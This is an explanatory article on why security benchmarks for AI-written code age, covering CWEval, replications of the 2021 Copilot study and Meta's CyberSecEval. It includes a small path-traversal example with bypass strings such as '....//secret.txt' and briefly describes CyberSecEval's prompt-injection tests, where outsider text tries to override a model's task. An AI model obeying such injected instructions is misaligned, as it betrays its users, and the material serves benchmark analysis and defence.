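# Why AI security benchmarks for code are seldom maintained or re-run

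## What a security benchmark for code contains and how it ages

A security benchmark for code is a fixed set of programming tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and AI companies use to compare AI models. Some benchmarks test whether the code a model writes is vulnerable to attack. Others test whether a model can find, exploit or repair vulnerabilities in existing software. In these tests the model works as an agent, which means it runs commands, reads the output and chooses its next step. Scores from both kinds of benchmark appear in research papers and in system cards, the documents developers publish at a model's release to report how they tested it.

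A benchmark is software, and many of its parts change or go out of date after publication. The models it tests change too. Yet Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) observe in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* that security benchmarks rank models only once. To judge an old score, a reader has to know which parts produced it and what has happened to them since.

### One task from prompt to score

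Benchmark authors take much of their vocabulary from two public catalogues. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, numbers types of software weakness. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists specific known vulnerabilities in specific products. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that one type of weakness can cause many vulnerabilities, so many CVE records often share a single CWE entry. To test code writing, an author can pick a CWE number and invent a task in which a programmer could easily make that mistake. A test of attack or repair needs vulnerable software, and CVE records identify many examples. The benchmark SEC-bench takes its tasks from these records.

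Take an invented task about path traversal, the subject of MITRE's *CWE-22*. A program has this weakness if it builds a file path from outside input and fails to keep the path inside the intended directory. The attacker's usual tool is the sequence "../", which most operating systems read as "go up one directory". The prompt, meaning the text that the model receives, is the start of a Python file:

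```python
import os
PICTURES = "/srv/pictures"

def read_picture(name: str) -> bytes:
    """Return the contents of the picture file called `name`.
    `name` is what a visitor typed into the website."""
```

The comment makes it plain that a stranger chooses the name, but it does not mention security. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEVAL*, leave such hints out of their prompts on purpose, to imitate a user who knows or cares little about vulnerabilities. Suppose the model adds these two lines:

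```python
    with open(os.path.join(PICTURES, name), "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

The program runs in an environment, which is a container, a packaged system holding the software and files for the task that anyone can rebuild from a recipe. This one holds Python, the picture cat.png in the picture directory, and the file secret.txt one level above that directory. The harness is the software that sends the prompt with settings such as the maximum length of the answer, extracts the code from the reply, puts it into the container, runs the tests and records the results.

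The oracle is the procedure for determining whether the output is correct or secure, and here it consists of two tests. The functional test requests "cat.png" and compares the result with the real picture. The security test requests "../secret.txt" and checks whether the program returns its contents. The model's program passes the functional test and fails the security test, so the verdict is "works, insecure". The score is some average of such verdicts over many tasks and many attempts.

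A careful author also writes reference solutions. Peng and colleagues supply a secure program, which has to pass both tests, and an insecure one, which has to pass the functional test and fail on security. If either behaves otherwise, something is wrong with the task. (Some authors call the reference solution itself the "oracle", which can confuse a reader who moves between papers.)

The same function could also be used in an agent benchmark. The agent would get a command line and have to find the contents of secret.txt by attacking a small website that runs the insecure version. The oracle would compare the agent's answer with the file. In a repair task, the agent would edit the function, and the oracle would then run the functional test and the attack again.

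### Static and dynamic oracles

The two tests above are dynamic, meaning they run the program and observe what it does. A static oracle searches the source code for insecure patterns without running it, usually with an existing tool such as GitHub's CodeQL. *Asleep at the Keyboard*, a 2021 study of the coding assistant Copilot, relied on CodeQL. CodeQL has a rule for this weakness. The bad example in the rule's documentation, *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, is a web program that takes a file name from a request, joins it to a picture directory and opens the result, much as the invented program does. The good example first resolves every "../" and then checks that the path still starts with the permitted directory.

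Static analysis is easy to apply to many programs because nobody has to write an attack for each task, and *SEEK* (2026), a paper on secure code generation, defends its use for large-scale scoring for this reason. But programmers can write the same behaviour in many ways. Peng and colleagues examine a CodeQL rule for incomplete checks on web addresses, which searches for a few particular Python operations. It catches two insecure programs, misses two others that differ only slightly in wording, and flags a secure one. Coverage also depends on the programming language, the framework and the set of rules, as Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, so a program can pass static analysis and still have a vulnerability that an actual attack would expose.

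Dynamic tests detect the behaviour however the programmer wrote the code, and they can detect more than wrong output. A time limit exposes a program that an attacker can stall, and a memory checker exposes a C program that reads beyond its own data. But a dynamic test only tries the attacks its author thought of, so a program rated "secure" has only withstood those attacks. *MACGen* (2026), which uses CWEval to test a code-writing system, notes that each CWEval task focuses on a single way of triggering a vulnerability. In the picture task, a program that deletes every "../" from the name would pass, but an attacker could still enter "....//secret.txt", which the deletion turns into "../secret.txt".

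### Why working code and secure code need one score

A benchmark that scores only security would count an empty function as a success, because the function has no path traversal vulnerability and cannot return a secret. Testing functionality and security on separate sets of tasks does not fully solve this, because a model could do well on algorithm puzzles in the functionality tasks and avoid anything risky in the security tasks.

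Suppose a model writes ten programs for the picture task. Eight work, and three of those also resist the attack. The remaining two programs are empty. The plain secure rate is five in ten, because the empty programs count as secure. The joint rate, for programs that both work and are secure, is three in ten. Among the working programs, five in eight are insecure, which is the figure that matters to a developer who accepts code after running it and seeing that it works.

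Benchmarks often allow a model several attempts at a task. If the model produces *n* programs and *b* of them pass both tests, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − C(*n*−*b*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs out of *n*. If three of ten programs pass both tests, the estimate is 30% for one attempt and 1 − 21/45, or about 53%, for two. A later comparison therefore has to use the same number of attempts.

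### What changes after release

The environment usually breaks first. A container recipe downloads packages from the internet, and those packages vanish or change. *BeyondSWE* (2026), which rebuilds old code repositories for agents to work on, lists unavailable packages, outdated programming interfaces and missing system libraries among the obstacles. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the backlog of such defects "benchmark maintenance debt". That paper studies Terminal-Bench, a general test of agents at the command line.

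A broken environment often lowers scores, but it can also raise them. In one Terminal-Bench task, a faulty build left the test with no correct answer to compare against, and the test accepted outputs that the repaired version rejects. Security tasks are especially prone to inflated scores. If a test checks whether a program leaks secret.txt and the rebuilt container lacks that file, every program looks secure. Rebuilds can also lower scores on exploit tasks, which need the old, vulnerable version of a product and become impossible if the rebuild installs the patched version.

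Static oracles age because their rules change. A new release of CodeQL may stop flagging a safe pattern, or start flagging a vulnerable one that the previous release missed, so the same program can get a different verdict. MITRE also issues numbered versions of the CWE list and publishes a new ranking of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses every year, so a benchmark that took its topics from one year's ranking matches current priorities less well over time.

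Some errors are present when a benchmark is released but go unnoticed for years. Buchanan and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task whose test required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, a condition missing from the instructions. Such an error goes unnoticed until a model finds a valid solution that breaks the unstated condition, which better models do more often. The picture task could easily contain an error from the start too. Suppose its author copies the pattern that GitHub marks as good and checks that the resolved path starts with "/srv/pictures". The path "/srv/pictures-private/id.png" also passes that check, so the "secure" reference solution would serve private files, and the task's single attack would not detect the flaw.

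Once a provider withdraws a model, people outside the company can't test it again and have only the published score. Anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can still run it. Providers also remove settings. Santos de Moura and colleagues used the same randomness setting for every model in their study except GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which accepted only their default.

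Limits that were ample for one generation of models can be too low for the next. CWEval originally allowed 2,048 tokens (word fragments) per answer. Newer models spend tokens on reasoning before they answer and may use up the allowance before writing any code. Santos de Moura and colleagues raised the limit to 65,536 for most of the models they ran. Time and memory limits affect agents in the same way, since a correct but slow solution counts as a failure.

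Successful benchmarks become contaminated and saturated. Contamination can happen when tasks are published on the web, often with their reference solutions, and end up in the training data of later models. Those models may then recall answers that earlier models had to work out. Saturation happens when the leading models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. At 97% or 98%, a single faulty task can decide the ranking. Adding new tasks can counter both problems, but it doesn't fix old tasks that have broken.

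### Maintenance, reproduction, replication and re-runs

Maintenance is work on the benchmark after its release: repairing tasks and software, correcting the scoring, issuing versions and answering reports of faults. Adding an attack on "/srv/pictures-private" to the picture task and publishing the result as version 1.1 would be maintenance. *CI-Repair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing automated build processes, sets out a routine of re-validating the tasks periodically, replacing outdated components with the nearest version that still runs, and changing the reference answers as little as possible.

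In a reproduction, another group tries to obtain a published result with the original materials. It might download the picture task, run it on the same model and see whether it gets the published 30% again. In a replication, another group tests the finding with new or updated materials. If the finding was that models write code that doesn't check file paths, the group could write twenty path tasks of its own and see whether the checks are still missing.

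The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, defines the terms slightly differently and reserves "replicated" for results obtained with materials that the second team developed entirely on its own. Older papers may use "replicated" and "reproduced" in the opposite senses, because ACM swapped its definitions of the two words in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020).

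A re-run applies an existing benchmark to models released after the benchmark was first published, such as giving the 2024 version of the picture task to a 2026 model. Re-runs often include a little maintenance. When Santos de Moura and colleagues ran CWEval on newer models, they raised the output limit and made three minor fixes to the tests.

These four activities serve different purposes. Only a re-run shows how newer models perform on the old tasks, but it keeps every fault in them. A reproduction can establish that the published number follows from the published materials, but it will not expose a faulty test, because the test gives everyone the same wrong result. Replication can show that a finding does not depend on one set of prompts or one analyser. If it disagrees with the original, the cause may lie in the tasks, the tools or the models, and separating them takes further work.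 Only maintenance makes the benchmark itself more accurate, but it also makes new results harder to compare with earlier ones.

### When to leave a benchmark alone

Suppose a model from 2024 scored 40% on version 1.0 of a benchmark and a model from 2026 scores 55% on version 1.1. The 15-point difference combines a change in the models with a change in the test. A frozen benchmark avoids this problem, and it can be better for measuring change over time even if it has known faults, provided the faults affect old and new models about equally. Freezing is also safer if the old models are no longer available to score on the new version.

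Correcting a task also takes judgement. When a task's instructions don't match its test, a maintainer can add the missing condition to the instructions or relax the test. Buchanan and colleagues mostly prefer to relax the test, because they argue that spelling out what the grader expects gives the agent part of the solution. Two competent maintainers could therefore repair the same benchmark and produce tasks of different difficulty.

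Freezing a benchmark biases comparisons between model generations when a fault affects one generation more than another. For example, an output limit can cut off reasoning models before they finish, or a test can reject correct solutions that only stronger models find. Leaving such faults in place makes progress look smaller than it was.

The usual compromise is to number the versions and keep the old ones. Buchanan and colleagues want each release to include a fingerprint of every task and a public record of what changed. The shared collection Inspect Evals also numbers its evaluations. The policy of *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for engineering design by AI agents, is to give each rebuilt environment its own version and keep results from different versions separate. Connecting the results of two versions requires running the same models on both, which costs money and is possible only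 while those models are still available.

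## Asleep at the Keyboard: a 2021 test replicated in 2023 and re-run in 2025

GitHub released Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types, in June 2021. Two months later, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) published *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, the first systematic study of how often Copilot's suggestions contain security weaknesses. Researchers have reused the study's tasks at least twice. A group in Canada and New Zealand gave the Python tasks to a newer version of Copilot in 2023, and a Swiss group gave a smaller set to 15 open-weight models in 2025.

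### The 2021 test

Pearce and colleagues started from MITRE's 2021 ranking of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. They left out seven, mostly because CodeQL could not detect them or because the fault would lie outside the file that Copilot was completing. For each of the other 18 they prepared three scenarios, 54 in all, with 25 in C and 29 in Python. They took some scenarios from CodeQL's documentation and some from MITRE's examples, and invented the rest.

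A scenario is a short unfinished program whose obvious completion could contain the weakness. In one scenario, Copilot had to write Python code that unpacks a tar archive, a bundle of files, into a particular folder. Files in the archive can have absolute paths, which would put them elsewhere on the disk, so a safe program has to check the paths first. All seven distinct programs that Copilot produced were vulnerable.

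Copilot worked only inside a code editor at the time, so someone had to open each scenario by hand, position the cursor and ask for up to 25 suggestions. Scripts then inserted each suggestion into the program, fixed trivial errors such as a missing brace, and removed duplicates and anything that would not compile. In 40 of the scenarios, CodeQL 2.5.7 checked the results only for the weakness that the scenario was about. The researchers reviewed the programs by hand in the other 14, where they could not express the weakness as a CodeQL rule.

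"Asleep at the Keyboard" gave Copilot the benefit of the doubt by counting a suggestion as safe if it built an unsafe database query but stopped before sending it. The paper also did not check whether a program did what its comment asked, so a program that updated a database record instead of deleting it could still pass as secure.

Copilot produced 1,084 usable programs for the 54 scenarios, and 477 of them (44%) were vulnerable, including 50% of those in C and 38% of those in Python. The study also tested 17 variants of a single prompt about SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a database query, and 18 scenarios in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The rates were lower for the SQL variants (37%) and for Verilog (28%), which brought the overall figure down to the "about 40%" that people usually quote. Every scenario involved code that is easy to get wrong, so this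 figure does not estimate how much of Copilot's everyday output was vulnerable.

In the SQL variants, the surrounding code strongly affected the results. With the plain prompt, 6 of 25 programs were vulnerable, compared with 0 of 18 when the file already contained a safe database function and 17 of 18 when it contained an unsafe one. Editing these scenarios for reuse may therefore change the score.

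### The 2023 replication

In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (2023), Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues repeated the 29 Python scenarios with a 2023 version of Copilot and CodeQL 2.12.4. They report that the share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%, and conclude that Copilot had improved but still suggested insecure code.

The replication's starting figure for 2021 contains a copying error. For one scenario about passwords written into the code, Pearce and colleagues found 11 vulnerable programs out of 21, but the replication's table lists the original result as 1 out of 22. With the correct numbers, the 2021 share of vulnerable programs is 219 of 571, or 38.35%, so the fall is slightly larger than reported. The replication's introduction also gives a different pair of figures, 35.35% and 25.06%. The second equals the table's 112 vulnerable programs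 divided by 447, the total given in the paper's discussion, but the programs in the table add up to 411.

These slips matter less than the changes in method. The setting that controlled the number of suggestions no longer worked, and Copilot returned a random number each time. Majdinasab and colleagues therefore asked repeatedly and collected up to 55 suggestions per scenario. They also removed duplicates more strictly, comparing the structure of programs and ignoring names and comments, whereas the 2021 study had compared programs token by token. The number of programs fell from 25 to 1 in one login scenario and rose from 10 to 31 in a scenario about file permissions, so the file-permissions scenario now counts 31 times as much as the login scenario in a pooled percentage.

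CodeQL changed as well. Pearce and colleagues had written their own queries for the tar scenario and the three scenarios on hard-coded credentials, but these did not run on the newer version. The replication used other queries for the same weaknesses, which flagged no programs in the four scenarios. The old queries had flagged 30 of 72. Majdinasab and colleagues name the new CodeQL version as one reason for the drop in hard-coded credentials.

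People judged 12 of the Python scenarios both times, possibly by different standards. Three of these concern password storage. In 2021 a program failed if it hashed passwords with MD5 or a single round of SHA-256, which were already too weak. Majdinasab and colleagues write that they ignored the algorithm's strength because they thought it irrelevant to the weakness being tested. Elsewhere they credit the new Copilot with more secure hashing, so it's hard to tell how they treated weak algorithms. They also marked most answers to one of these scenarios as not vulnerable when the answers contained errors.

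The table regroups the counts from the two papers, with the copying error corrected, to show where the fall comes from. The last column weights every scenario equally, so scenarios with more programs don't count for more.

| Python scenarios | Vulnerable, 2021 | Vulnerable, 2023 | Average per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 under CodeQL, no reported change of query | 81 of 263 (30.8%) | 74 of 216 (34.3%) | 31.4% → 29.0% |
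| 4 under CodeQL, new query | 30 of 72 (41.7%) | 0 of 53 (0%) | 51.7% → 0% |
| 3 on password storage, judged by people | 40 of 61 (65.6%) | 3 of 46 (6.5%) | 66.3% → 4.0% |
| 9 others, judged by people | 68 of 175 (38.9%) | 35 of 96 (36.5%) | 42.6% → 24.0% |
| All 29 | 219 of 571 (38.4%) | 112 of 411 (27.3%) | 41.3% → 20.9% |

The four scenarios with new queries and the three on password storage account for about two thirds of the fall in the per-scenario average. Without these seven, the pooled share rises slightly, from 34.0% in 2021 to 34.9% in 2023. The per-scenario average still falls, from 36.0% to 26.9%, almost entirely because of the nine other scenarios that people judged.

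Copilot itself may have improved. In February 2023 GitHub announced a filter against common insecure patterns, including hard-coded credentials, SQL injection and path injection. This makes a real improvement in credentials quite plausible. But the query also changed in the credentials scenarios, so the published numbers cannot show how much of the drop to zero came from the filter.

### Separating the assistant from the scanner

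The replication compared old programs under an old scanner with new programs under a new scanner. Running the new scanner on the old programs, and the old scanner on the new programs, would separate the effect of changing the programs from the effect of changing the scanner. Each number in this table is an invented count of vulnerable programs out of 100.

| Invented example | Old scanner | New scanner |
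|---|---|---|
| Old Copilot's programs | 40 | 30 |
| New Copilot's programs | 36 | 28 |

The score fell 12 points, from 40 to 28, mostly because the scanner changed. The unchanged old programs score 30 under the new scanner, so the scanner accounts for 10 points and Copilot for 2. If Copilot's change is measured under the old scanner instead, Copilot accounts for 4 points and the scanner for 8. The two splits differ because the new rules don't flag some pattern that the old Copilot wrote more often. Someone who saw only the 40 and the 28 would probably credit Copilot with the fall. The published comparison would look the same if the old programs had scored 39 under the new scanner, in which case Copilot would account for 11 of the 12 points.

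The extra measurements would have taken little work. Copilot can give different answers to the same prompt on different days, so Pearce and colleagues archived every suggestion they received. The new CodeQL run took less than 17 minutes, and the archive of old Python programs is not much larger than the new set. Majdinasab and colleagues could also have run the old version of CodeQL on the new programs, which would have let them use the original queries for the four problem scenarios. For the scenarios that people judge, the same readers could mark old and new programs in mixed order without knowing which is which. Both sets would need the same rule for removing duplicates.

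Real scanners can give different results on the same code after an update. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran CodeQL releases from 2021, 2024 and 2026 on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, half taken before a security fix and half after. The newer releases flagged more of the vulnerable snapshots, but also more of the fixed ones, at nearly the same rate. In one 2023 case from the web server software HAProxy, the 2024 release flagged both the vulnerable and the fixed version, and the 2026 release flagged only the fixed one. Tang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, who ran 114 CodeQL versions on 3,993 known vulnerabilities and found that 21 detections disappeared after a version change.

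Tang and colleagues warn that the CodeQL releases they compared differ in how they read source code as well as in their rules, so they do not treat the differences in results as the effect of an upgrade. Their results also cover C and C++, while the replication used Python. Still, the results make it hard to guess even the direction of the error. A newer scanner that flags more code would have hidden part of an improvement in Copilot. But a rule can also become less active. In one release, GitHub lowered its confidence rating for the Ruby rule on hard-coded credentials, and the rule stopped running by default.

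### The 2025 re-run on open-weight models

*From Model to Breach* (Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) dropped the 14 scenarios that CodeQL could not mark, so that the test would need no human judge. Of the 40 left, it kept only the 17 in Python. Four of these contained mistakes that could have confused a model, such as missing imports, wrong file extensions, or a function that reused the name of an imported one. The mistakes had been in the public set for four years.

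The scenarios were also designed for a tool like Copilot, which can fill a gap in the middle of a file. Many models only continue a text from left to right, so Vallez and colleagues rearranged some code to put the gap at the end. They set the harness to stop each answer at the end of the function or after the first assignment, to keep models from adding further code with other vulnerabilities. Each model then wrote 25 completions per scenario, 425 in total.

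The percentages below are out of the programs that compiled. A base model has learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Vallez and colleagues rewrote the 17 scenarios as plain English requests and tried 11 wordings of each.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned, English requests |
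|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B | 26.4% | 26.4% | 24% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 27.5% | 37.4% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 20.9% | 16.6% | 18% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 32.8% | 10.4% | 15% |
| StarCoder-2 15B | 32.2% | 12.0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 28.2% | 11.5% | 18% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30.5B | not tested | 18.2% | 27% |

Two other versions of CodeLlama, specialised in Python, scored 24.8% and 30.4%. In 2021, 33.1% of the programs that Copilot wrote for the same 17 scenarios were vulnerable. The comparison is rough because the scenarios have changed since then and Vallez and colleagues do not report removing duplicates.

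They conclude that the security of open-weight coding models "has remained largely unchanged over the past three years", and they connect this with developers almost never reporting such tests. But the oldest models in their table belong to the CodeLlama family, whose paper appeared in August 2023, a little more than two years before theirs, so the table includes no models from the start of that period. They ran older models such as GPT-J and CodeGen on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems with functional tests, but ran the security test only on the best performers. (They give the cut-off as a HumanEval score above 95%, which no model in their results reaches.)

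For the period the table covers, the claim holds reasonably well among base models, whose scores range from 20.9% to 32.8% with no obvious trend. Instruction-tuned models seem to have improved considerably. The two older ones, from the CodeLlama family, scored 26.4% and 37.4%, while the five newer ones, from other families, scored between 10.4% and 18.2%. However, both older models come from one developer.

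The second experiment weakens the case that models have improved. With English requests, Qwen3-Coder wrote vulnerable code 27% of the time, compared with 24% for the older CodeLlama 34B. The other four families still did better than both CodeLlama models. Some newer instruction-tuned models therefore seem to do better on these scenarios, but the newest one in the table may not.

Seventeen scenarios are too few to show much more than that. If a model changes from always safe to always vulnerable on one scenario, its score moves by 5.9 points. The gap between Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder in the main test is 6.7 points, slightly more than one scenario can account for. The 25 completions add little information, because Vallez and colleagues used a low randomness setting, at which a model tends to give much the same answer each time.

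Small changes in wording can produce such a jump. CodeLlama 34B received two differently worded English requests for the same web page with a personal greeting. All 25 programs written for one request let an attacker insert code into the page, while none written for the other did, because they used a standard function that neutralises such input by default. A larger set of scenarios would average out some of these effects.

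Like the 2021 original, the test also doesn't check whether the code works. Vallez and colleagues call a program valid if it compiles, so even an empty function would count. StarCoder-2's instruction-tuned version has one of the lowest vulnerability rates, at 12.0%, but it solved only 11.6% of HumanEval when it generated code from left to right, as it did in the security scenarios. It solved 62.2% in a chat format. Some of its apparently secure programs may therefore not work. Broken code is a less likely explanation for the 11.5% vulnerability rate of Qwen2.5-Coder's instruction-tuned version, which solved 86.6% of HumanEval, but nobody can rule it out without running functional tests like CWEval's on the security scenarios.

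### A new score for the same programs

Vallez and colleagues also argue that a plain percentage treats a minor weakness like a severe one. They therefore propose a score they call Prompt Exposure. For a request *x* with *N* rewordings it is

PE(*x*) = log₂ [ (1 / (*N* + 1)) × Σ 2^*S* × *P* × *R* ], or 0 if the result is negative.

The sum runs over the original request and its rewordings. *S* is the typical severity of the weakness on the 0 to 10 scale of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), *P* is the share of valid programs that are vulnerable, and *R* is the estimated likelihood that a person would use that wording. The same kind of average over all 17 requests gives the model's overall score, Model Exposure. Because severity is in the exponent, one more point of severity counts as much as doubling the share of vulnerable programs.

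CodeLlama 70B had the highest share of vulnerable programs with English requests, 32%, but the new score, Model Exposure, ranks it best of the seven models, at 3.9. Many of its failures were cross-site scripting, the weakness in the greeting page, which has the lowest severity in the set, 6.4. CodeLlama 34B came last with 4.9, partly because it failed on the unsafe loading of outside data, which has a severity of 8.8. Whether this ranking is better depends on how well a single severity represents a whole class of weakness, and Vallez and colleagues concede that real cases within a class vary widely.

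The scores for single requests also indicate that the replacement query in the 2023 replication probably missed a path traversal weakness. One of the two path traversal requests, apparently the one about the tar archive, scored 6.9 or 7.0 for all seven models, out of a maximum of 7.7 set by the severity of the weakness. A score that high is possible only if more than half of the programs were vulnerable. The replication found no vulnerable programs among six from the 2023 Copilot. It would be odd if Copilot had avoided a weakness in 2023 that all seven of these models produced. Running the query on the seven archived programs from 2021 would settle whether it misses the weakness.

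### What each group could reuse

Pearce and colleagues published the scenarios, their scripts and Copilot's answers in a permanent archive. Each scenario is a single short file for static analysis, so the later groups did not have to rebuild a container or install an old product. Each scenario is also labeled with the one weakness to look for, so a later group can check for it with a different tool.

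The parts of the 2021 test that depended on particular people or a particular version of Copilot could not be reused. Copilot had no version number during its technical preview, so Majdinasab and colleagues could not reproduce the original result and did a replication instead. They also needed a new way of collecting suggestions and new judges. Two of them first marked 12 programs together to agree on an approach, then divided the rest and cross-checked 20, agreeing on 18. This shows that they were consistent with each other, but not with the judges of 2021. Marking a sample of the archived programs would have tested that as well.

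Vallez and colleagues dropped every scenario that needs a person to read the code, which made the test much easier to repeat on new models. This also removed four of the twelve weaknesses in the Python set completely: unrestricted file uploads, missing authentication, exposure of sensitive information and poor protection of passwords. These are hard to recognise from a pattern in the code, and a score on the remaining 17 scenarios does not measure them.

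Vallez and colleagues do not state which version of the CodeQL scanner they used, so a later group that gets a different result will also have trouble telling whether the models or the scanner's rules caused the difference. By July 2026 CodeQL had reached version 2.26.1, with 497 security queries in its default set (GitHub, *CodeQL 2.26.1*, 2026). The models in the 2025 table are open-weight, so a later group could at least run them again under the new version.

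The two later groups worked separately. Vallez and colleagues started from the 2021 files and do not cite the 2023 replication by Majdinasab and colleagues, who had already run into the incompatible queries. Majdinasab's group put its scenarios, programs and scripts in a public repository. Vallez's group also promises its code and data, but the link in the first version of its 2025 paper leads to an anonymised placeholder, so readers cannot use it to get the four corrected scenarios.

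## CyberSecEval: a benchmark maintained by a company

Meta has owned CyberSecEval from the start, whereas the groups that reused the tasks from *Asleep at the Keyboard* each made their own repairs. Meta released the benchmark in December 2023 in PurpleLlama, its public repository of security tools, and has published three further versions. It also uses the benchmark to test its own Llama models. The suite now covers many risks, such as whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but every version has kept the original test for insecure code.

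### How the detector builds and marks the test

*Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) builds its test around a static analysis tool, the Insecure Code Detector, which has 189 rules for 50 CWE weaknesses in eight programming languages. Some rules are plain text patterns, and others run on the analysis tools Semgrep and Weggli. The rules search for insecure practices, such as calling the C function strcpy, which copies text without checking that it fits in the space provided. A match does not prove that an attacker could exploit the code.

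Meta ran the detector over a large body of open-source code and turned the insecure lines it found into two kinds of prompt. In the autocomplete test, the model is given the ten lines before the insecure one and has to continue the code. In the instruct test, the prompt is a request for similar code, such as "Write me code to parse a CSV file in C", which another language model writes from the insecure line and its surroundings. The detector then searches the tested model's answer for any insecure pattern it can detect, not only the one that led to the prompt. The pass rate is the share of answers in which the detector finds no insecure patterns.

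This automation produced 1,916 samples, compared with the 89 scenarios that Pearce and colleagues prepared for Copilot. But because the same tool selects the tasks and marks the answers, the benchmark neither tests for nor detects weaknesses that the tool has no rule for. The source code is also public, so models may have been trained on it. Bhatt and colleagues recorded the repository behind each task drawn from this code so that developers could exclude it from their training data.

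CyberSecEval tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families and found that they wrote insecure code in 30% of cases on average. The instruction-tuned version of Meta's own Code Llama 34B passed 75% of the tests.

### What 79% recall does to a score

Bhatt and colleagues checked the detector against 50 model answers per language that they labelled by hand. Of the programs the detector flagged, 96% were insecure (its precision), and it found 79% of the insecure programs (its recall).

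Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and the detector flags 300 of them, the average rate in 2023. At 96% precision, 288 of the 300 are insecure and 12 are false alarms. If recall is 79%, the total number of insecure programs is 288 / 0.79, or about 365. The reported rate would be 30%, but the true rate would be about 36.5%, and 77 insecure programs would count as passes. The true rate is the reported rate multiplied by precision / recall, which is about 1.22 here.

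Bhatt and colleagues consider the detector accurate enough to judge a model's overall tendency, but it can misrank models because the share of mistakes it misses depends on how a model writes code. Suppose a later model also writes 365 insecure programs in 1,000, but uses newer libraries that the rules don't cover, so recall drops to 60%. The detector finds 219 of them and raises the same 12 false alarms. The reported rate falls from 30% to 23%, although the later model's code is no more secure.

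Keeping the test accurate would therefore require new rules, and a new hand-labelled sample for each generation of models. The original sample was also small. If 30% of the labelled answers were insecure, the recall figure for any one language is based on about 15 programs.

### The criticism

Peng and colleagues criticise CyberSecEval's first two versions, and built CWEval partly in response to the problems they describe. They find the prompts vague, because ten lines of context or a summary written by a language model often do not make clear what the program should do. The original code also depends on libraries and other files that are difficult to set up, so the benchmark cannot test whether an answer works, and even an empty function passes.

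Bhatt and colleagues foresaw the problem of useless answers and added a quality score called BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of an answer matches the original code. The original code is insecure, so a model that reproduces it gets a higher BLEU score than one that writes a safer version, but fails the security test. In the 2023 results, models with higher BLEU scores generally passed the security test less often. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that better coders write more insecure code, but comparing answers with insecure code could account for part of that pattern.

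The third criticism is that the detector misses most of the insecure code that comes with the benchmark. When Peng and colleagues ran it on the 1,916 insecure samples, it flagged only 562 (29%). They blame syntax errors and missing dependencies in the incomplete snippets, though Meta had designed the detector to handle incomplete code. The result suggests that in many tasks a model could copy the original insecure snippet and pass. Recall on model answers may not be 29%, however, since models usually write more complete programs than these snippets.

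The prompts can also push scores the other way. One instruct prompt asks for a C function that fills an array using rand(), a random number generator the detector always flags, so a model can pass only by ignoring the request. *Instruct Prime*, a revised set of prompts made outside Meta, leaves out tasks that are insecure by design and removes names and comments that give away the weakness. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) uses this set and counts 1,404 prompts in it, 512 fewer than in Meta's. In *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, Hariharan, Majid and colleagues also find that the suite's main drawbacks are in its insecure-code detection.

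The factor of 1.22 corrects only for the detector's errors, such as missed weaknesses, which make models look safer than they are. It doesn't correct for prompts that demand insecure code, which make models look less safe. Applying it to a published score therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often a model writes insecure code when the prompt doesn't require it.

### What Meta added and what it changed

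*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024) added tests for prompt injection, in which text from an outsider contains instructions meant to override the model's task, and for abuse of the code interpreters attached to models. Version 3, from July 2024, added social engineering and offensive cyber operations. Version 4, from 2025, added AutoPatchBench, which tests whether an agent can repair software vulnerabilities, and CyberSOCEval, which tests malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports. Meta's *Llama Protections* presents these additions as a way to measure defensive capabilities as well as risks.

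Meta's documentation for version 4 still lists the instruct and autocomplete tests. Their prompts seem to have changed little before August 2025. That month, a developer removed invalid prompts from the instruct set, according to Exceeds AI, which generates summaries of programmers' work. These summaries are a weak source, and this one calls the benchmark's prompts "training data" and doesn't explain what made them invalid, but it identifies the exact change in the repository.

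The detector changed more. In November 2024 the project replaced its original files with CodeShield, a tool that Meta had released with Llama 3 to catch insecure code as a model writes it. A month later the project dropped Weggli, which the 2023 detector had used for C and C++. Exceeds AI also records this removal. Meta's *CodeShield* page describes only Semgrep rules and text patterns, which cover more than 50 weaknesses in eight languages.

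The 96% and 79% that Bhatt and colleagues reported apply to the 2023 detector. To compare a score from 2023 with one from 2025, someone would have to run both detectors on the same answers, just as the Copilot replication needed both versions of CodeQL. The 562 flagged samples probably also come from the old detector, and repeating that count with CodeShield would be an easy way to test whether the change helped.

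Meta changes the version number when it adds new tests, so readers cannot tell from the name "CyberSecEval 3" which detector produced a score. The scoring software has also changed. In October 2025 a developer fixed a bug in the insecure-code rate for runs with several models at once, so rates from earlier runs of that kind may be wrong. Exceeds AI describes the bug as critical. Anyone who installs CodeShield as a package may get older rules than those in the repository, since piwheels' *codeshield* page lists only two releases, from 18 and 19 April 2024.

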